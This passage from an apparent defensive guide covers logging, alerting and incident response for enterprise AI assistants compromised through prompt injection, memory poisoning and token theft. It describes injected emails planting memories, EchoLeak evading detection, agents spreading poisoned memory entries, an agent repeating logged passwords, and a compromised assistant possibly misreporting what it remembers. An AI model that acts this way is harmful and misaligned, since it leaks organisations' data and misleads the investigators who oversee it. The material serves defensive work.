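| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Who used it and when, and which files and emails it read or changed. Microsoft keeps these for 180 days by default. | No conversation text in the audit log, and no record of memory changes |
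| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Conversations, sign-ins, app records and administrators' changes | OpenAI keeps the logs for only 30 days, and Business plans do not get them. |
| Claude Enterprise | An activity feed, chats and files, and transcripts of sessions in several Claude apps | The simpler log export has no chat text, and its published list has no connector or memory events. |
| Google Workspace | A list of connected apps and their scopes | The list shows what an app may read, not what it has read. |
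| Slack | The scopes of every installed app | The scopes do not show which messages an app has searched. |

Google and Slack also keep audit logs, whose contents depend on the subscription plan. An organisation should use its test to check whether these logs record each search a connector makes and each file it requests, because they may be the only evidence when a thief uses a stolen token without going through the assistant.

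For each item Copilot uses, Microsoft's audit log records the item's name, its sensitivity label and whether Microsoft detected an injection in it. A detected injection is worth investigating immediately, but an item with no detection may still contain one, since EchoLeak got past Microsoft's detection. For agents built with Copilot Studio, the log gives only an ID for the conversation, and a separate tool "attempts to retrieve the chat text". In August 2025 Zack Korman described a way to make Copilot use a SharePoint file without recording the file's details. Microsoft has since fixed this, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025). Microsoft charges extra to log how staff use other companies' AI apps, and an administrator has to turn that logging on.

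OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* advises customers who need logs for more than 30 days to download them continuously. New events appear within minutes, so the feed is fast enough to use for alerts. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, a guide for copying this data into other systems, lists tables for app authorisations, app activity and "memory context". The table names don't show whether an investigator could trace a memory to the email it came from, so this is another point to check in the test.

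Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes a feed that records the user, time and network address for each event. It covers hundreds of event types, including changes to the Google Drive integration and to Claude Code's memory. Transcripts of sessions in Claude Code and Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office tasks) include the content of connector calls. On Anthropic's developer platform, logging starts only once the customer enables it, so nobody investigating a break-in can recover events from before then.

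### Events that deserve an alert

A new connector, or a new scope for an existing one, is the easiest event to act on, because it is rare and someone can ask the employee about it. After the break-in at Context.ai, Vercel published the ID of Context.ai's Google app so that other organisations could look for it in their own accounts. An organisation that keeps a dated list of its apps can run this check in minutes.

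Search volume is better at revealing a stolen token than an injection. If Ruth's assistant normally reads 100 items a day, a thief who copies 112,000 will stand out, but an injection that adds fifty will look like a busy afternoon. Search terms may be a better sign of an injection, for example if the assistant searched for "salary" or "password" when Ruth had asked about a delivery date. Requests from an unfamiliar network address are another warning sign. A thief with a token can finish copying within minutes, as at Cloudflare, so a weekly review would help to establish what happened but would not stop the theft.

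The clearest sign of poisoning is a memory change soon after the assistant reads email from outside the organization, but Copilot has no log that would show this. As a partial substitute, an administrator can export the memories of high-risk users every week and compare each export with the last. When a new entry appears, the administrator can check the audit records for the emails and files Copilot read that week. This narrows down the possible sources but doesn't prove which message was responsible.

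An organisation should keep its logs somewhere the assistant cannot search. In ten SafeClawArena tasks, the user asks the agent to read its recent logs and list its tool calls. The platform masked passwords on the screen but wrote them to the log in full, so the agent could repeat them.

### Responding to a compromise

The order of the response matters, because some steps destroy evidence that later ones need:

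1. Stop the assistant.
2. Revoke its tokens at both ends.
3. Preserve the logs.
4. Export and inspect the memory.
5. Remove what the assistant has saved since the first exposure.
6. Change every secret within reach.
7. Notify those affected.

Stopping the assistant means stopping its scheduled and mail-triggered tasks too, since these can run while nobody has a chat open. Turning memory off is the wrong way to do this in Claude, because doing so for the organisation permanently deletes every member's entries. In Copilot, Microsoft says that the same step stops the assistant from using saved memories but does not delete them. Details that Copilot has inferred from old chats are deleted 30 days after memory is turned off, so investigators have to export them before then.

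Revoking tokens at both ends means disconnecting the connector in the assistant and withdrawing the app's permission in Google, Microsoft or Slack. If an administrator only disconnects the connector, a stolen copy of the token may still work. If they only withdraw the permission, Ruth may see an error message and reconnect the app, so the administrator should block the app until the investigation is over. An access token already in use may also keep working until it expires.

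Before anyone deletes a hostile email, investigators should save it, along with the logs, the relevant chats and the list of connected apps. According to itelio, users can delete an entry in Copilot's communication memory only by deleting the message it came from, so deleting the email could remove both the attacker's instructions and the evidence of what Copilot learned from them. Because of OpenAI's 30-day limit on logs, the records of an attack that began in March may be gone by June unless the organisation has been downloading them.

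Administrators can find Copilot's saved and inferred memories by searching mailboxes for items of the type "IPM.Contact" and looking in the "CopilotMemory" folder. This search does not cover custom instructions, which the user has to export. As of August, Microsoft planned to release a record of earlier versions of memories in September 2026, and organisations should check whether they have this feature and have turned it on. Investigators should read the export in a plain text editor, because the compromised assistant could give a false answer about what it remembers, and pasting the entries into another assistant could pass the attack on.

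Removing only the obviously hostile entry is often not enough. In MemoryDojo, agents that acted on a poisoned memory sometimes saved what they had done, which created new poisoned entries, and some systems rewrote older, harmless ones. With adapted text, 37% to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved any poison, depending on the memory system, retrieved at least one of these copies, which would have remained after the original was deleted.

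The safer rule is to remove everything saved or changed since the assistant could first have read the hostile text. If the email reached Ruth on 3 March and someone noticed the problem on 20 June, that means everything saved or changed since 3 March. Checking when entries were created is not enough, because the assistant may have rewritten a January entry in April. If the product gives no reliable dates, the organisation should clear the whole memory and let Ruth restore what she needs from a copy that she has read. The organisation also has to delete the hostile message and any chats that quote it, after saving copies as evidence, or the assistant may add the same material to its memory again.

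Changing secrets before the mailbox is secure can make matters worse, because a thief who can still read Ruth's mail will receive every password-reset link. Once the mailbox is secure, the organisation should first change the credentials that give the most access, such as administrator passwords and cloud keys, and then look for other credentials in everything the assistant could reach. Vercel warned its customers that deleting their accounts would not protect them, because the stolen secrets could still open other systems.

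Organisations often start notifying people of a breach before they have all the facts. Under the GDPR, an organisation generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The first count of victims may be too low, as it was at Vercel and Salesloft, so the organisation should state in any early notice what it has not yet ruled out. It should also send the notice to anyone who received a message, file or calendar invitation from the assistant during the attack, because those may contain false information or hostile instructions.

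Before reconnecting the assistant, the organisation should repeat the attack on its test copy and then make a few related requests in the cleaned account, using markers instead of real data. In Copilot, skipping the clean-up would undo much of the response, because turning the memory feature off does not delete saved memories. Copilot can start following the attacker's entry again as soon as someone turns the feature back on, even if the organisation has replaced the tokens and deleted the hostile email.
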